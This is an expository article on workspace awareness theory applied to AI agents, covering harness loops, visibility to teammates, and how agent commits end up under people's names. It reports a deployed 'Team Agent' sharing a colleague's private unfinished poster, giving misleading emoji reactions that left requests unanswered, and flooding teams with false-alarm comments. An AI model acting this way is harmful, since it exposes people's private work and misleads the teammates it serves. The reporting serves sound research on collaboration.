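# Workspace awareness of AI agents: who, what, where, when and how

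## Workspace awareness and the basics of AI agents

Workspace awareness is one person's up-to-the-moment understanding of another's interaction with a shared workspace. Two people sorting photographic slides on a light table each know, without trying, that the other is there, what the other is doing and at which end of the table. The term belongs to computer-supported cooperative work, the study of how groups use software together. Carl Gutwin and Saul Greenberg, computer scientists at the universities of Saskatchewan and Calgary, developed the concept from the mid-1990s on. The fullest account is *A Descriptive Framework of Workspace Awareness for Real-Time Groupware* (Gutwin and Greenberg, 2001), which appeared in the 2002 volume of the journal *Computer Supported Cooperative Work*.

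They studied how people keep track of one another. Many teams now also share their files, code and records with AI agents. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can act toward a goal over many steps. It can change a shared file without any physical movement for teammates to see. How much of this work a team can still perceive depends on what workspace awareness consists of and how people normally get it.

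### The problem in early groupware

Groupware is software that several people use together. In real-time groupware, they use it at the same moment from different places. Gutwin and Greenberg's example is GroupSketchpad, a shared whiteboard program. What one person draws also appears on the other's screen, but each can scroll to a different part of the drawing. The only sign of a person's hands and body is a telepointer, a small cursor that shows others where that person's mouse is. There is no sound. Once two people have scrolled apart, they can find out what the other is doing only by asking. *A Framework of Awareness for Small Groups in Shared-Workspace Groupware*, an earlier draft of the same work, suggests recreating this experience at a real whiteboard by putting blinders on everyone, blocking their ears and making them stand right up against their own part of the drawing.

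They blame three things. First, screens, mice and keyboards carry only a fraction of what eyes and ears pick up in a room. Second, acting on a computer gives off less information than acting on a physical thing. Lifting an object off a table and carrying it away takes a long, visible movement, while selecting an object and pressing "delete" takes hardly any. Third, much groupware did not show people even the limited information the system had. The second cause bears most directly on agents, since nearly everything they do, like pressing "delete", involves little visible movement.

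People in the same room can stay aware of each other without any design effort, but in software somebody has to decide what to show and then build it. For this reason, *Workspace Awareness for Groupware* (Gutwin and Greenberg, 1996) described the designer as facing a "blank slate".

Workspace awareness builds on older research in military aviation on situation awareness, a pilot's grasp of what is going on around the aircraft. Mica Endsley had divided situation awareness into three levels: perceiving the relevant things, understanding them, and predicting what they will do next. Gutwin and Greenberg treat workspace awareness as a special case in which the situation is other people's activity. But a fighter pilot loses track because the cockpit presents more than anyone can take in, while a person sorting slides in groupware loses track because the software passes on too little. Gutwin and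 Greenberg therefore concentrate on getting information to people in a usable form, and say less about what people conclude from it.

They also borrow the psychologist Ulric Neisser's model of how people keep their awareness current. What a person already knows directs where they look, and what they see there changes what they know, which directs where they look next. Keeping up this awareness is secondary to the person's actual aim of sorting the slides, so any real effort spent looking up information competes with that work.

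### What the framework covers

The definition is narrower than the everyday meaning of "awareness". It covers people and how they act on the workspace, so knowing that a document has grown by a page does not count unless one also knows something about the colleague adding to it. It is also limited to the time and space of the task. Knowing who is around the office and free to chat is a different kind of awareness, as is following whose turn it is in a conversation.

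Gutwin and Greenberg also deliberately limit their framework to groups of two to five people working at the same time around a bounded, flat, medium-sized surface such as a whiteboard, map or tabletop. The tasks mainly involve making, arranging or exploring visible objects; decision-making is secondary because it involves less handling of objects. The work is what they call mixed-focus, meaning that each person often shifts between individual and shared work. An agent that works through a large code base overnight meets almost none of these conditions, so applying the framework to agents stretches it beyond its intended scope.

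### The elements

Gutwin and Greenberg break workspace awareness down into elements, each a kind of knowledge that answers a who, what, where, when or how question. Ten of these elements concern the present.

| Element | Question it answers | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Is anyone in the workspace? | Who |
| Identity | Who is participating? Who is that? | Who |
| Authorship | Who is doing that? | Who |
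| Action | What are they doing? | What |
| Intention | What goal is that action part of? | What |
| Artifact | What object are they working on? | What |
| Location | Where are they working? | Where |
| Gaze | Where are they looking? | Where |
| View | Where can they see? | Where |
| Reach | Where can they reach? | Where |

Most of these are common sense, as the authors admit, but a few need explaining. Authorship links an action to the person carrying it out. Someone can know everybody in the room and still not know who moved the photograph. An artifact is any object in the workspace that people work on, which in an office today might be a file, a ticket, a customer record or a drawing. View is everything a person could see from where they are, and gaze is the part they are looking at. Reach is the area in which a person can change things. It can be larger than the view. For example, someone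 who runs a find-and-replace on a long document changes pages that aren't on their screen.

The remaining elements concern the past.

| Element | Question it answers | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Action history | How did that operation happen? | How |
| Artifact history | How did this artifact come to be in this state? | How |
| Event history | When did that event happen? | When |
| Presence history | Who was here, and when? | Who |
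| Location history | Where has a person been? | Where |
| Action history | What has a person been doing? | What |

The six rows contain only five differently named elements because action history appears twice. Under "how" it means the way one operation came about, and under "what" it means the series of things a person has been doing. There is no table for the future because beliefs about the future rest on inference, and the authors doubted that designers could support them.

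The list came partly from earlier research and partly from watching people. Gutwin and Greenberg had nine pairs lay out a two-page newspaper spread from paper cuttings, three pairs finish a concept map and two pairs assemble the plan of a cathedral from cardboard pieces. They also spent about six hours in the production room of a student newspaper and about four with air traffic controllers at Calgary airport. They describe these studies as informal and following no single method, and in some of them a researcher sat in as one of the partners. The studies give decent support for the list as a vocabulary but don't show that it is complete, and Gutwin and Greenberg expected particular tasks to call for further kinds of knowledge. They also didn't want every element on the screen, since nobody needs a display of location if each person always works in the same area.

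### How people gather the information

People around a table get their awareness from each other's bodies, the objects on the table, and talk and gesture, and each of these sources has its own mechanism.

Consequential communication is information that others pick up from someone's activity, although the activity was not meant to inform them. The standard example comes from Donald Norman, a writer on design, whom Gutwin and Greenberg quote. When an airline captain reaches across the cockpit to lower the landing-gear lever, the first officer sees the movement without having to pay attention. The captain moves the lever to lower the gear, and the first officer learns of it as a by-product.

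The term comes from the human-factors researcher Leon Segal. In *Effects of Checklist Interface on Non-verbal Crew Communications*, Segal (1994) describes the person acting as more an emitter than a sender, with the observer turning what they see into communication. Car passengers do this all the time. They may infer that somebody is tailgating when the driver glances often at the mirror, or that the driver is lost when the glances are at street signs. They can do so only because they know what driving involves.

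Segal also measured the effect, using video recordings of 12 two-pilot crews in a flight simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. Four crews used a paper checklist, four used a manual electronic one on a touch screen, and four used an electronic one that automated about 70% of the items. In each crew one pilot flew while the other ran the checklist. Coders noted when a pilot handled their own checklist display and when the other pilot looked across at it.

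Segal's NASA report found that flying pilots looked across at their partner's display for only about 2.4% of the flight. The share of that looking time during which the partner was handling the display was 60% with the manual electronic checklist, 72% with the automated one and 12.5% with paper, for an average of 48%. This result has become well known in a slightly misleading form. Gutwin and Greenberg quote Segal as finding that pilots spent most of their time, over 60% of it, looking across at a partner's display while the partner was using it, but the percentage is a share of looking time, not of the whole flight.

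In the corrected results, pilots rarely glanced over, and in the electronic cockpits they did so mostly when there was a hand on the screen. In nine of the 12 crews, a touch by one pilot led directly to a look by the other more often than chance would predict. Some of the gap between paper and electronic crews is unsurprising, because the paper crews had far less to touch. But from paper to electronic, the checklist pilots' activity rose about threefold, while the share of looks that coincided with it rose about fivefold. Segal takes this to mean that the visible handling itself drew the eye. The crews talked at about the same rate with either checklist. It is unknown whether any of this made them fly better, because the performance ratings were too poor for Segal to claim a causal link.

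Feedthrough is the information that others get from seeing or hearing an object change. The same change gives feedback to the person who makes it. For example, people across the room can tell what somebody is doing from the sound of a tool, such as the snip of scissors. When the actor is in plain sight, feedthrough adds to what people can already see. It matters more when the actor is out of sight or has already left. At Calgary airport, the departures controller could not follow everything that the arrivals controller did. But when an aircraft's status on the departures screen changed from "approaching" to "landed", the departures controller could work out what the arrivals controller had just been doing. The departures controller needed training to make that inference, and the screen showed only the end state of the aircraft.

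The third mechanism is intentional communication, in which people give information on purpose through speech, writing or gesture. The obvious form is direct conversation, though Gutwin and Greenberg saw people share information this way mainly when someone asked a question or when the group was dividing up the work. People also overhear conversations between others. Navigation teams on navy ships, for example, talk on an open circuit, and experienced members listen in to check on junior ones. Finally, people talk aloud as they work, without addressing anyone in particular. In the newspaper task, participants would say "I'm going to cut this article" as they picked up the scissors. London Underground controllers did this less directly, by cursing or singing snatches of song, and their colleagues could still tell what was happening. Such remarks interrupt less than speaking to a specific person,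 and they take almost no effort.

### What people use it for

Gutwin and Greenberg name five activities that workspace awareness makes easier. The first is moving between solo and joint work. Dealers in a financial trading room, for example, would wait to speak until a colleague had finished writing a ticket or swallowed a mouthful of lunch. The second is communication, which gets simpler because a listener who knows which piece the speaker is holding and where it might go can understand "do you think that it will fit?" The third is coordination, from avoiding each other's hands over a crowded drawing to deciding who should take which job next. The fourth is anticipation, as when the Calgary controllers moved the cursor over an incoming aircraft before the neighbouring region had offered to hand it over. The fifth is giving help that suits the moment, as when a participant found a triangular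 piece for the cathedral and put it in place for a partner who had not asked.

### How an AI agent works

Software developers were among the first to work alongside agents every day, and their tools show the general pattern. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, define an agent as a language model that executes in a loop to fulfil a goal, with access to tools through which it can act on its environment. The software around the model is the harness. A language model by itself only produces text, so it is the harness that opens files, runs commands and contacts other systems. The loop goes like this:

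1. A person gives the agent a task in writing. The harness combines it with standing instructions and a list of the available tools, and sends all of this to the model.
2. The model produces a response. This is either a closing message or a tool call, meaning a request to act, such as reading a file, running a command or calling an API (an interface through which one program uses another).
3. The harness carries out the tool call, in some set-ups only after a person has approved it, and collects the result.
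4. The harness adds the tool call and its result to the history and sends the lengthened history back to the model.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model produces a response with no tool call in it.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives a small example in its developer documentation. The task is to fix the failing tests in one file. Tests are short programs that check whether other code works. The model's first response is a tool call to run the tests, and three fail. It then makes further tool calls to read two files, edit one and run the tests again, and all three pass. Its last response is a sentence reporting that the bug is fixed. A larger job can take dozens of tool calls, and *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an engineer's account of OpenAI's coding agent, says that one request could lead to hundreds.

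Companies count turns differently. Bolin uses "turn" for everything from a person's message to the final reply. In Anthropic's documentation, a turn is a single pass through the loop, so the test-fixing example takes four turns.

Bolin also notes that the main product is often the changed code, not the closing message. The message mostly signals that the agent has stopped and that control has returned to the user.

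The model can access what has happened so far only through the history that the harness sends it. GitHub's *The agent loop*, which documents the code-hosting company's coding agent, describes each pass as one call to the model that includes all earlier tool calls and results. The history therefore grows with every step and can outgrow the context window, the maximum amount of text that a model can handle in one call. When the history nears that limit, the harness replaces the older part with a summary. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in a job may be lost when this happens.

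A session log is the stored record of an agent's messages, tool calls and results during one task. In Anthropic's system, each session has an identifier, and the harness writes the transcript to disk on the machine where the agent runs. Developers can also have the transcript copied elsewhere. A person can use the identifier to resume the session later, with the files the agent read and the actions it took still in its history. Developers can also have the harness archive the full transcript just before it makes a summary.

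How closely people watch the loop varies. Robbes and colleagues describe permissions that people set for each tool, which determine whether the harness runs it freely, runs it only with a person's approval each time, or blocks it. Letting tools run freely is attractive because the developer can do something else. Nobody watches a background job, which is agent work that runs on a server or on a schedule. The person who gave the agent its task is the initiator. The other people in the group are teammates, who may have had no part in the loop.

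### Commits and pull requests

For a software team, the shared workspace is largely the repository, which holds a project's files and the history of changes to them. People add to that history in commits, which are saved sets of changes, each stored with an author's name, a time and a short message describing what changed. The message can end with commit trailers, which are labelled lines such as "Co-authored-by". Agents can make commits too, usually by running the same commands that a developer would type into a terminal (a text window for controlling a computer). Robbes and colleagues observe that the agent often writes the message itself instead of asking the user for one.

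A pull request is a proposal to merge one or more commits into another version of the project, usually the main one. It has a title and a summary, and is posted on a site such as GitHub, where other people can read the changes, comment on them and decide whether to accept them. Some agents open pull requests themselves, and some of these also revise their work when a developer asks for changes, adding another commit and often a written reply. Agents can also be given tasks publicly on these sites. Teams keep lists of issues, also known as tickets, which describe bugs to fix or features to add. On some projects, a person can assign an issue to an agent as they would to a colleague, and the text of the issue becomes the agent's instructions. In one case that Robbes and colleagues cite, a user assigned an issue to an agent called OpenHands, which responded with a pull request.

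## What agent work leaves for others to notice

An agent has no body for teammates to watch. It acts through tool calls, and teammates can notice a call only if it changes something or software displays it. What a team notices therefore depends on what the agent does and where.

Suppose a product manager asks an agent to postpone a launch by a week. The agent searches the team's shared folders for every mention of the date. It then corrects the launch plan, which a designer has open, and changes the due dates of thirty tickets that nobody has looked at for days.

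### Changing things and only reading them

The designer sees the date in the launch plan change. This is ordinary feedthrough, and it works while the designer is looking at that part of the page. The designer still learns less than they would from watching a colleague type. Editors such as Google Docs and Overleaf show collaborators each other's cursor movements, selections and edits as they happen. *Show Me Your Prompts!* (Joshi and Yeh, 2026) explains that these editors keep private whatever a writer types to the built-in AI, so everyone else sees finished text appear as if someone had pasted it in.

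Feedthrough from a ticket depends on somebody looking at it. If an agent changes a ticket while nobody is watching, a developer who opens it on Thursday can still notice the change, provided they remember the old date. If the agent has changed the ticket twice in the meantime, the ticket itself shows only the last value. Notifications shorten the delay, but they can also take up developers' time. *Working with Agentic "Teammates"* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that more than 20 teams at a large technology company used over five months. "Team Agent" had its own account and worked in the teams' chats, documents and bug trackers. One participant said that it left a string of comments on existing documents, many of them false alarms, and that developers spent part of the next morning going through the notifications. The agent also turned informal brainstorming into new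 documents, which another participant said nobody had ever opened.

The search of the shared folders produces no feedthrough, because feedthrough requires an object to change and reading a file doesn't change it. The same is true when a person reads a file. People at a table can still notice a colleague reading because they see the colleague bent over the plan, but that is consequential communication, which requires a body. Others can't perceive an agent's reading unless software displays it. A server may log each access, but people learn of it only if they think to check the log.

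Agents read a lot, and what they read shapes what they do. In the test-fixing example from Anthropic's documentation, only one of the five tool calls edited a file; the others read files or ran tests. Team Agent treated every file in a shared folder as equally current and confidently quoted stale notes in discussions. Its teammates had little chance of catching the mistake before it quoted them. One participant had left an unfinished poster in the team folder and didn't want anyone to see it yet. When a colleague asked how the poster was going, the agent posted the link.

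People can't be sure a conversation is private if they can't tell whether an agent is reading it. Qadri and colleagues interviewed 17 people from 11 teams, picked for their varied views. One compared Team Agent to "big brother", and some moved sensitive conversations, such as those about hiring, to places the agent could not see. The agent also privately messaged people about their tone, which several of them disliked, so unseen reading is probably only part of the explanation. The interviews can show that these things happen but not how often.

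### Four settings

A shared document or canvas comes closest to the tabletops that Gutwin and Greenberg had in mind, because everyone can see the work. *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (2026) looks specifically at people and agents working there at the same time. If the software gives the agent a visible cursor, the initiator and teammates can watch it move, so they still get something like consequential communication. Without a cursor, they see only the edits. The initiator can also read the chat panel, which holds the original request and the AI's reply. Teammates get intentional communication only if the agent or the initiator leaves a comment.

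Teammates seem to want more than that. Joshi and Yeh had eight pairs write short persuasive essays in a purpose-built editor, where one partner wrote with AI help while the other watched. They compared four versions, in which the watching partner saw nothing of the AI use, a label reading "Generated by AI", the prompt and the original text once the writer had accepted the result, or the whole process live, including the typing of the prompt. All 16 participants ranked the version with details after acceptance first or second, and the version that showed nothing third or fourth. Writers' reported comfort did not differ significantly between the four, even though earlier research had found that people often dislike being watched as they write. However, 16 people is a small sample in which to find such a difference. The watchers also had nothing else to do, and someone busy with their own chapter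 might want to see less.

The harness can print each tool call and its result, even for reads, in a terminal on the initiator's machine as the work proceeds. This is the closest equivalent in agent work to seeing the captain's arm reach for the landing-gear lever. The short remarks a model produces between tool calls, such as "I'll check the configuration file next", resemble the way people talk aloud while laying out a newspaper. But the makers of a harness choose which steps to print and in how much detail.

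Teammates working elsewhere cannot see the initiator's terminal. They also get no feedthrough until somebody shares a commit, because the agent is changing the initiator's copy of the files. They then receive the changed code, along with any information in the commit message and the pull request. A teammate in the same room could glance at the initiator's screen, but the scrolling text would reveal little beyond the fact that an agent is running.

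An API call into a shared system, such as the ticket tracker in the launch example, reverses part of this. Teammates have access to the changed object immediately, but they can't watch the change being made, because the call goes directly to the server and no one selects a field or types a date. The initiator may see the call in the agent's stream of steps. Speed makes this worse for everyone. A person working through thirty tickets by hand would take long enough that a colleague who disagreed might speak up after the third, but an agent could finish before anybody has opened one. Team Agent tagged one team's vice president in 16 separate engineering bugs, and when it made a run of edits in a shared document, the software gave people no easy way to isolate or undo them.

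Messages that agents send to the whole team in shared systems can also mislead. At work, a colleague's emoji on a message often means that they have seen it or are dealing with it. Team Agent reacted to messages too. One participant said that requests for help then went unanswered because everybody assumed somebody was dealing with them, when only the agent had reacted and it wasn't helping. Since everyone could see the reaction and it looked familiar, it did more harm than no reaction would have.

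The initiator of a background job loses most of their advantage while the agent works. Nobody sees the steps live, though someone may be able to review them later in a session log. Feedthrough arrives only when there is a result. Until then, a lack of change is ambiguous, since the job could be reading, stuck, or finished with nothing to change. People therefore have to rely mainly on intentional communication, meaning closing reports and questions. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026), a company article that also promotes one of its products, describes a manager who coached agents to save up their questions so that a person could answer them together. This reduces interruptions, but people hear about problems later. A teammate hears about a problem only if the agent posts the question somewhere they can read it.

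The table below gives the usual case for each setting. Its feedthrough column applies only to actions that change something and would be empty in every row for actions that only read.

| Setting | Person | Consequential communication | Feedthrough | Intentional communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared document or canvas | Initiator | Only if the software shows the agent moving | Immediate | Reply in the chat panel |
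| | Teammate | Only if the software shows the agent moving | Immediate, if looking at that part | Only if someone leaves a comment |
| Terminal | Initiator | Stream of tool calls, including reads | Changed files | Running remarks, closing message |
| | Teammate | None | None until someone shares a commit | Commit message, pull request summary |
| API call into a shared system | Initiator | Tool call in the stream, if watching | Changed record, on opening it | Closing message |
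| | Teammate | None | Changed record, on opening it or by notification | Only if the agent posts a message |
| Background job | Initiator | None live; session log afterwards | When a result arrives | Closing report, saved-up questions |
| | Teammate | None | When a result reaches a shared place | Only if the agent posts where they can read |

### The initiator sees steps, teammates see outcomes

Agent work is less evenly visible to a group than work at a light table, where two people get roughly the same view of each other. The person who starts the task knows what they asked for and can often follow the agent's steps, while teammates may see only the outcome. In *Workplace AI has a visibility problem. Here's how to fix it*, Wong describes a worker who researches a problem with AI and comes back with a polished recommendation. The team sees the recommendation, but often not the sources, assumptions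 or remaining doubts behind it.

Teammates cannot see the agent's steps, and they also get fewer signals from the initiator than before. A person who was stuck might once have asked the colleague at the next desk, and others would have overheard. Morris and Maes (2026) argue in *InquiryBits* that AI chat tools are moving such conversations into private exchanges, which reduces the shared awareness that teams use to coordinate.

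In *Students' Perception Accuracy of Partners' AI Use*, Graf, Beinstingel and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how badly people misjudge each other's AI use when they can't see it. They followed 103 pairs of students through a month-long programming project in which partners could see each other's commits but not the AI use behind them. Halfway through and again near the end, each student estimated how often their partner used AI for each of ten kinds of task, from debugging to building whole features. Students mostly assumed that their partners used AI as they did. Their estimates correlated at 0.73 with their own habits, but with their partner's reported habits at only 0.34 halfway through and 0.27 near the end. After the researchers statistically removed this assumption of similarity, the correlation that reflected knowledge of the particular partner was small, though it rose from 0.16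 to 0.23. Programming together in person during the first three weeks did not make the estimates accurate.

Students also estimated how much of their own and their partner's programming involved AI, and Graf and colleagues used the answers to check whether partners agreed on who relied on it more. At the start, 24% of pairs disagreed substantially, and near the end 14% still did. Pairs that disagreed more at the start got somewhat lower project grades, and the link was strongest among those with weaker earlier programming results. The study is observational and relies on students' own reports of their AI use, so it does not establish that the disagreement lowered anyone's grade. It also asked about chat and autocomplete, not agents. An agent that writes a whole feature hides more of the work from a partner, so there is no obvious reason to expect partners to judge each other's AI use more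 accurately.

Initiators also have a limited view of what their agents do. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what to let their AI assistants do, often worked out what an agent had been doing by reviewing its work during or after the task. One said of sub-agents, the helper agents that a main agent starts for parts of a job, that "you can't really perceive" what they are doing or which instructions they are following. An initiator in that position still knows what they asked for, which teammates do not.

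### Remote colleagues' terminals were always hidden

One could object that none of this is new, since remote colleagues don't watch each other's terminals either, and teams spread across the world have produced excellent software for decades.

For *Group Awareness in Distributed Software Development*, Gutwin, Penner and Schneider (2004) interviewed 14 developers by email and read the archives of three open-source projects: the operating system NetBSD, the Apache web server and Subversion, a tool for tracking changes to code. The developers rarely if ever met. NetBSD alone had 263 of them, and on all three projects people could change code almost anywhere, which increased the need to know what others were doing. Yet only four of the 14 could recall people duplicating work or working at cross purposes, and they mostly thought it had done little damage.

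The developers relied mainly on plain text. They read the project's mailing lists and, on two of the projects, followed a group chat. Some messages just announced a change, but most discussed a bug or a design, and anyone reading them could learn who was active, who cared about which part of the code and who knew the answers. Gutwin and colleagues compare this to overhearing a conversation in an office. Developers could also have every commit sent to them by email, but NetBSD had seen days with more than 100, and several developers found the emails tedious to read. Ten of the developers used a version-control system with a command that helped people keep track of who was editing which file, but none of them used the command.

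Overhearing works only if people talk where others can listen, and the projects insisted on this. One Apache developer said, "If it doesn't happen on list, it doesn't happen." Chat participants copied useful discussions back to the mailing list. On NetBSD, people who committed changes without suitable discussion first could expect a public or semi-public reprimand. When a developer built something without discussing it, others had little evidence of what that person was doing.

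By 2012 many projects had moved to GitHub, where commits are easier to follow. Dabbish, Stuart and colleagues (2012), in *Social Coding in GitHub*, interviewed 24 of its users and found that they inferred a surprising amount from visible activity. A burst of recent commits suggested that someone was committed to a project, a sequence of commits showed what its author was working towards, and a file's history showed whom to ask about it. Users mostly talked directly when they couldn't infer what they needed, for instance when a project owner couldn't tell why somebody had made a change. Steinmacher (2013) found 91 papers on supporting awareness in distributed software development and classified them with Gutwin's framework, so its vocabulary applies well beyond tabletops.

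The objection is right about the terminal, since distributed teams never depended on seeing each other's terminals. They relied instead on public discussion and on what they could infer from each other's commits, and agents weaken both.

An initiator who discusses a design with an agent in a private session has no need to raise it on the mailing list. Gutwin and colleagues warned in 2004 that tools showing developers who was changing what might "siphon off" public conversation. The concern applies more strongly to agents, because they can answer questions that a developer would otherwise have put to the group. The pull request then arrives without the discussion that used to come before it.

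People can also infer less from commits. When writing code took effort, a large amount of it showed that somebody cared and probably knew the subject. Graf and colleagues point out that a large volume of well-structured code may now reflect either real expertise or heavy use of AI. NetBSD developers liked to go first to the last person who had changed a file, since that person would still remember it well. If an agent made the change, the person behind it may never have read the code closely, and teammates may not realise that an agent was involved. There is also more to read. Anthropic mentions engineers having agents handle 500 bug fixes independently, and a developer who found 100 commits a day tedious is unlikely to follow those one by one.

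Reputation mattered too. GitHub users told Dabbish and colleagues that they cleaned up their code and wrote better commit messages because they knew people were watching, and one compared it to being on stage. A reprimand on NetBSD presumably worked for the same reason. An agent has no standing in the community to lose, so a team has to put the lesson into the agent's instructions or memory, and may not know whether it was saved. One of Team Agent's users described asking it to respond less often. It agreed, but the user didn't know where, if anywhere, it had stored the change.

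An initiator can restore much of what an open-source developer would overhear by giving the agent its task in a public channel and having it post its plan and questions there. Anthropic says that its own teams work this way. People and agents share threads in Slack, a workplace chat program, and new channels are open to the whole organisation by default. Its article explains that, for an agent, anything that isn't "written down and accessible" does not exist. This is much like the Apache rule, although the Apache developers wrote things down so that other people could follow along, while Anthropic's teams do so partly for the agents' benefit. This is the company's own account, and it includes no measurements of how much human colleagues take in from the threads.

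### Agents as remote collaborators

If agents resemble distant colleagues this closely, designers and researchers could treat them as remote human collaborators from the start, as Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose in *From Human-Human Collaboration to Human-Agent Collaboration*. The paper is the plan for a workshop at CHI 2026, a conference on human-computer interaction, so it offers an argument and a research agenda but no results.

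The argument is that a person and an agent are in much the same position as remote colleagues, who communicate through narrow channels such as text, share no physical surroundings, and have to signal explicitly what people in one room would see. Designers could then use decades of research on distributed teams. Yao and colleagues name workspace awareness as one area of that research to apply to agents, and ask what kind of display would let people follow an agent's focus and intent.

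The comparison works fairly well for this purpose. It draws attention to intentional communication, the mechanism that distance weakens least, and it suggests practices that distributed teams have already tried, such as announcing work before starting it and moving decisions out of private conversations. It also correctly predicts some failures. Someone who joined a remote team and silently edited documents overnight would cause much the same annoyance as Team Agent did.

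The comparison holds less well for the colleague on the other end. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that agents lack a body, lived experience and social accountability, and that they make unfamiliar kinds of mistake, such as inventing citations. They call the comparison a "generative heuristic", meaning a way to come up with ideas rather than a perfect match. The missing accountability is probably the most serious gap for awareness. Remote teams work because each member feels some obligation to keep the others informed and notices when they are confused. A designer who gives an agent a name, a friendly manner and an account in the team chat invites people to expect the same of it. Team Agent had all three in many teams, and people still misread its reactions as offers of help. Qadri and colleagues conclude that "teammate" is a misleading label for such a system. They don't favour "tool" either,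 since a tool does nothing until someone uses it, and suggest treating agents as a new kind of actor in an organisation.

The comparison with human teams may also set the aim too low. Yao and colleagues point to things that are difficult in purely human teams, including a lasting memory that records where each piece of information came from. Remote teams also don't know which files a colleague opened this morning, and most people would resent a system that reported it. But an agent's reads already pass through the harness as tool calls, so the information exists and only needs to be displayed. The objection to displaying it would come mainly from the initiator, whose requests are in the same record. The 80 professionals in the Morris and Maes study were broadly willing to share short summaries of their AI conversations with colleagues, but Wong reports that they became less comfortable as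 the audience grew.

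## Who: presence, identity and authorship

Gutwin and Greenberg split "who" into presence, identity and authorship. They could do this without considering what counts as one participant, because two people sorting slides at a table can usually see who is there, and whoever moved a slide is also the person to ask about it. Agents make all three harder to determine. For example, "Who changed this?" can have several correct answers, and the shared record often includes only one.

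### Several correct answers

Suppose a developer named Ines asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix how an app displays dates, and a teammate later wonders who changed the date code. The product was Claude Code, and the model version was whichever Claude model it was using that day. The running instance was one session with its own history, separate from another session Ines had open. Ines was the initiator, and the account was the name under which the change reached the repository, quite possibly her own.

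These identities can vary independently. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE* (Lu, Deng et al., 2026) describes a project in which agents translated a long mathematical proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The team ran GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 through two harnesses, Codex and OpenCode, so knowing the harness did not reveal the model. In a follow-up project, sessions of GPT-6 Astra started further sessions that worked in parallel on separate copies of the files. When such sessions share a product and a model, they can be distinguished only by instance.

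It can even be unclear who initiated an agent's work. In the proof project, a failed automatic check on a pull request could launch a repair agent without anyone requesting it at that moment. The initiator might then be the person who set up the automation or the person whose change failed the check, and a team has to decide which of them should answer questions about the repair.

| Identity | In the example | What a team needs it for |
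|---|---|---|
| Initiator | Ines | Asking about the reasons for a change, and having someone answer for it |
| Product | Claude Code | Applying rules about which tools people may use, and finding its settings |
| Model version | One Claude model | Finding related work after discovering a repeated mistake |
| Running instance | One session | Telling parallel agents apart, and finding the right session log |
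| Account | Ines's name or a bot's | Giving or withdrawing access |

The initiator usually matters most for everyday coordination. A reviewer who finds something odd in the date code wants to talk to Ines, who knows what she asked for and may know why the code looks that way. The model version matters less often and usually later. A team that discovers one model keeps mishandling time zones will want to check everything else that model changed, whoever asked for it.

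Software can depend on these identities too. Repair agents in the proof project put a label such as "[claude-review-fix]" in the first line of their commit messages. The review automation skipped commits with that label so that reviewing and repairing agents would not keep triggering each other. A separate safeguard stopped the automation after five labelled commits in a row. If an agent had omitted the label from one commit, the count would have restarted from zero.

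### How an agent's work gets its user's name

When an agent runs on a developer's own machine, its work appears under the developer's name unless somebody arranges otherwise. In the example, this happens as follows:

1. Ines sets up Git, the program that records versions of the code, when she gets her laptop. She enters her name and email address in its settings and stores a key that lets her upload changes to the team's server.
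2. She starts the agent in her terminal. The harness runs as one of her programs, so the commands it carries out use her settings and her key.
3. The agent edits the date code and makes a tool call to commit the change. Git copies Ines's name and email address from the settings into the commit's author field. It cannot distinguish a command that the harness issued from one that Ines typed.
4. If neither the harness nor the agent adds a trailer, the commit contains no mark of the agent.
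5. Ines or the agent uploads the commit. The server checks the key, which is valid, and accepts the change.
6. A teammate looks up who last changed that line and finds Ines.

Every program has worked as designed. The author field is ordinary text taken from a settings file, and the key shows only that the upload came from a person or program with Ines's access. The commit names the right initiator, but it omits the product, model version and instance, and it makes Ines look like the person who wrote the code. A teammate who only needs somebody to ask may never notice. This becomes a problem when the teammate assumes that Ines read those lines closely or remembers them.

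Marking the agent's part is optional. Robbes and colleagues describe agents that add themselves as co-authors in a trailer, appear as the main author, or add a line such as "Generated by: Claude". They also found repositories with standing instructions that the agent never sign a commit. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code lets users replace its attribution with any text, and that Cursor, an AI code editor, lets users and administrators turn its trailer off.

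### The MIP\* = RE repository

It is usually impossible to say how much agent work such marks miss, since nobody knows the total. The proof project is an exception, because agents produced every commit.

The project covers a central part of the proof of MIP\* = RE, a theorem about which problems a verifier can settle by questioning two provers who share quantum entanglement. Agents wrote all 126,367 lines of the finished Lean library. People set the milestones, decided what to do when the agents' version conflicted with the published proof, and inspected the final definitions. Lu and colleagues checked the author field and co-author trailers of all 2,778 commits in the repository's history as of 24 June 2026.

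| How the commit was marked | Commits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An agent's account as author | 464 | 16.7% |
| A person as author, an agent in a co-author trailer | 324 | 11.7% |
| A person as author, no agent mark | 1,990 | 71.6% |
| Total | 2,778 | 100% |

Only 788 commits, or 28.4%, had any mark of an agent. Someone who relied on the author field alone would attribute 83.3% of the commits to people, although people wrote none of them.

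Lu and colleagues explain that the gap arose in the same way as with Ines's commit. Early in the project, agents in local terminals inherited the Git credentials of the machines they ran on and committed without trailers. The team gave the agents their own accounts and set up co-author trailers only later. The team openly reports that agents wrote all the code, but it could correct the record only because it had run the sessions itself. An outsider with the same repository could not have confidently identified the other 1,990 commits.

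This is one repository, and its owners were still working out their tools. A project that sets up agent accounts on the first day should do much better. The missing marks did less harm here than they might elsewhere, because Lean checks a proof the same way whoever wrote it. Most teams have no such checker for a pricing rule or a privacy setting, so their reviewers rely more on knowing where a change came from.

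### A census of 180 million repositories

In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) looked for agents in World of Code, a research index of more than 180 million repositories. They searched snapshots from December 2024, October 2025 and April 2026 for four kinds of trace, and checked 495 of the results by hand. In the table, precision is the share of checked results that were correct.

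| Trace | What the search looks for | Example | Precision in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot account | The agent's own email address in the author field | OpenHands | 100% |
| Message signature | Set phrases or trailers in the commit message | "Generated by Replit" | 90.5% |
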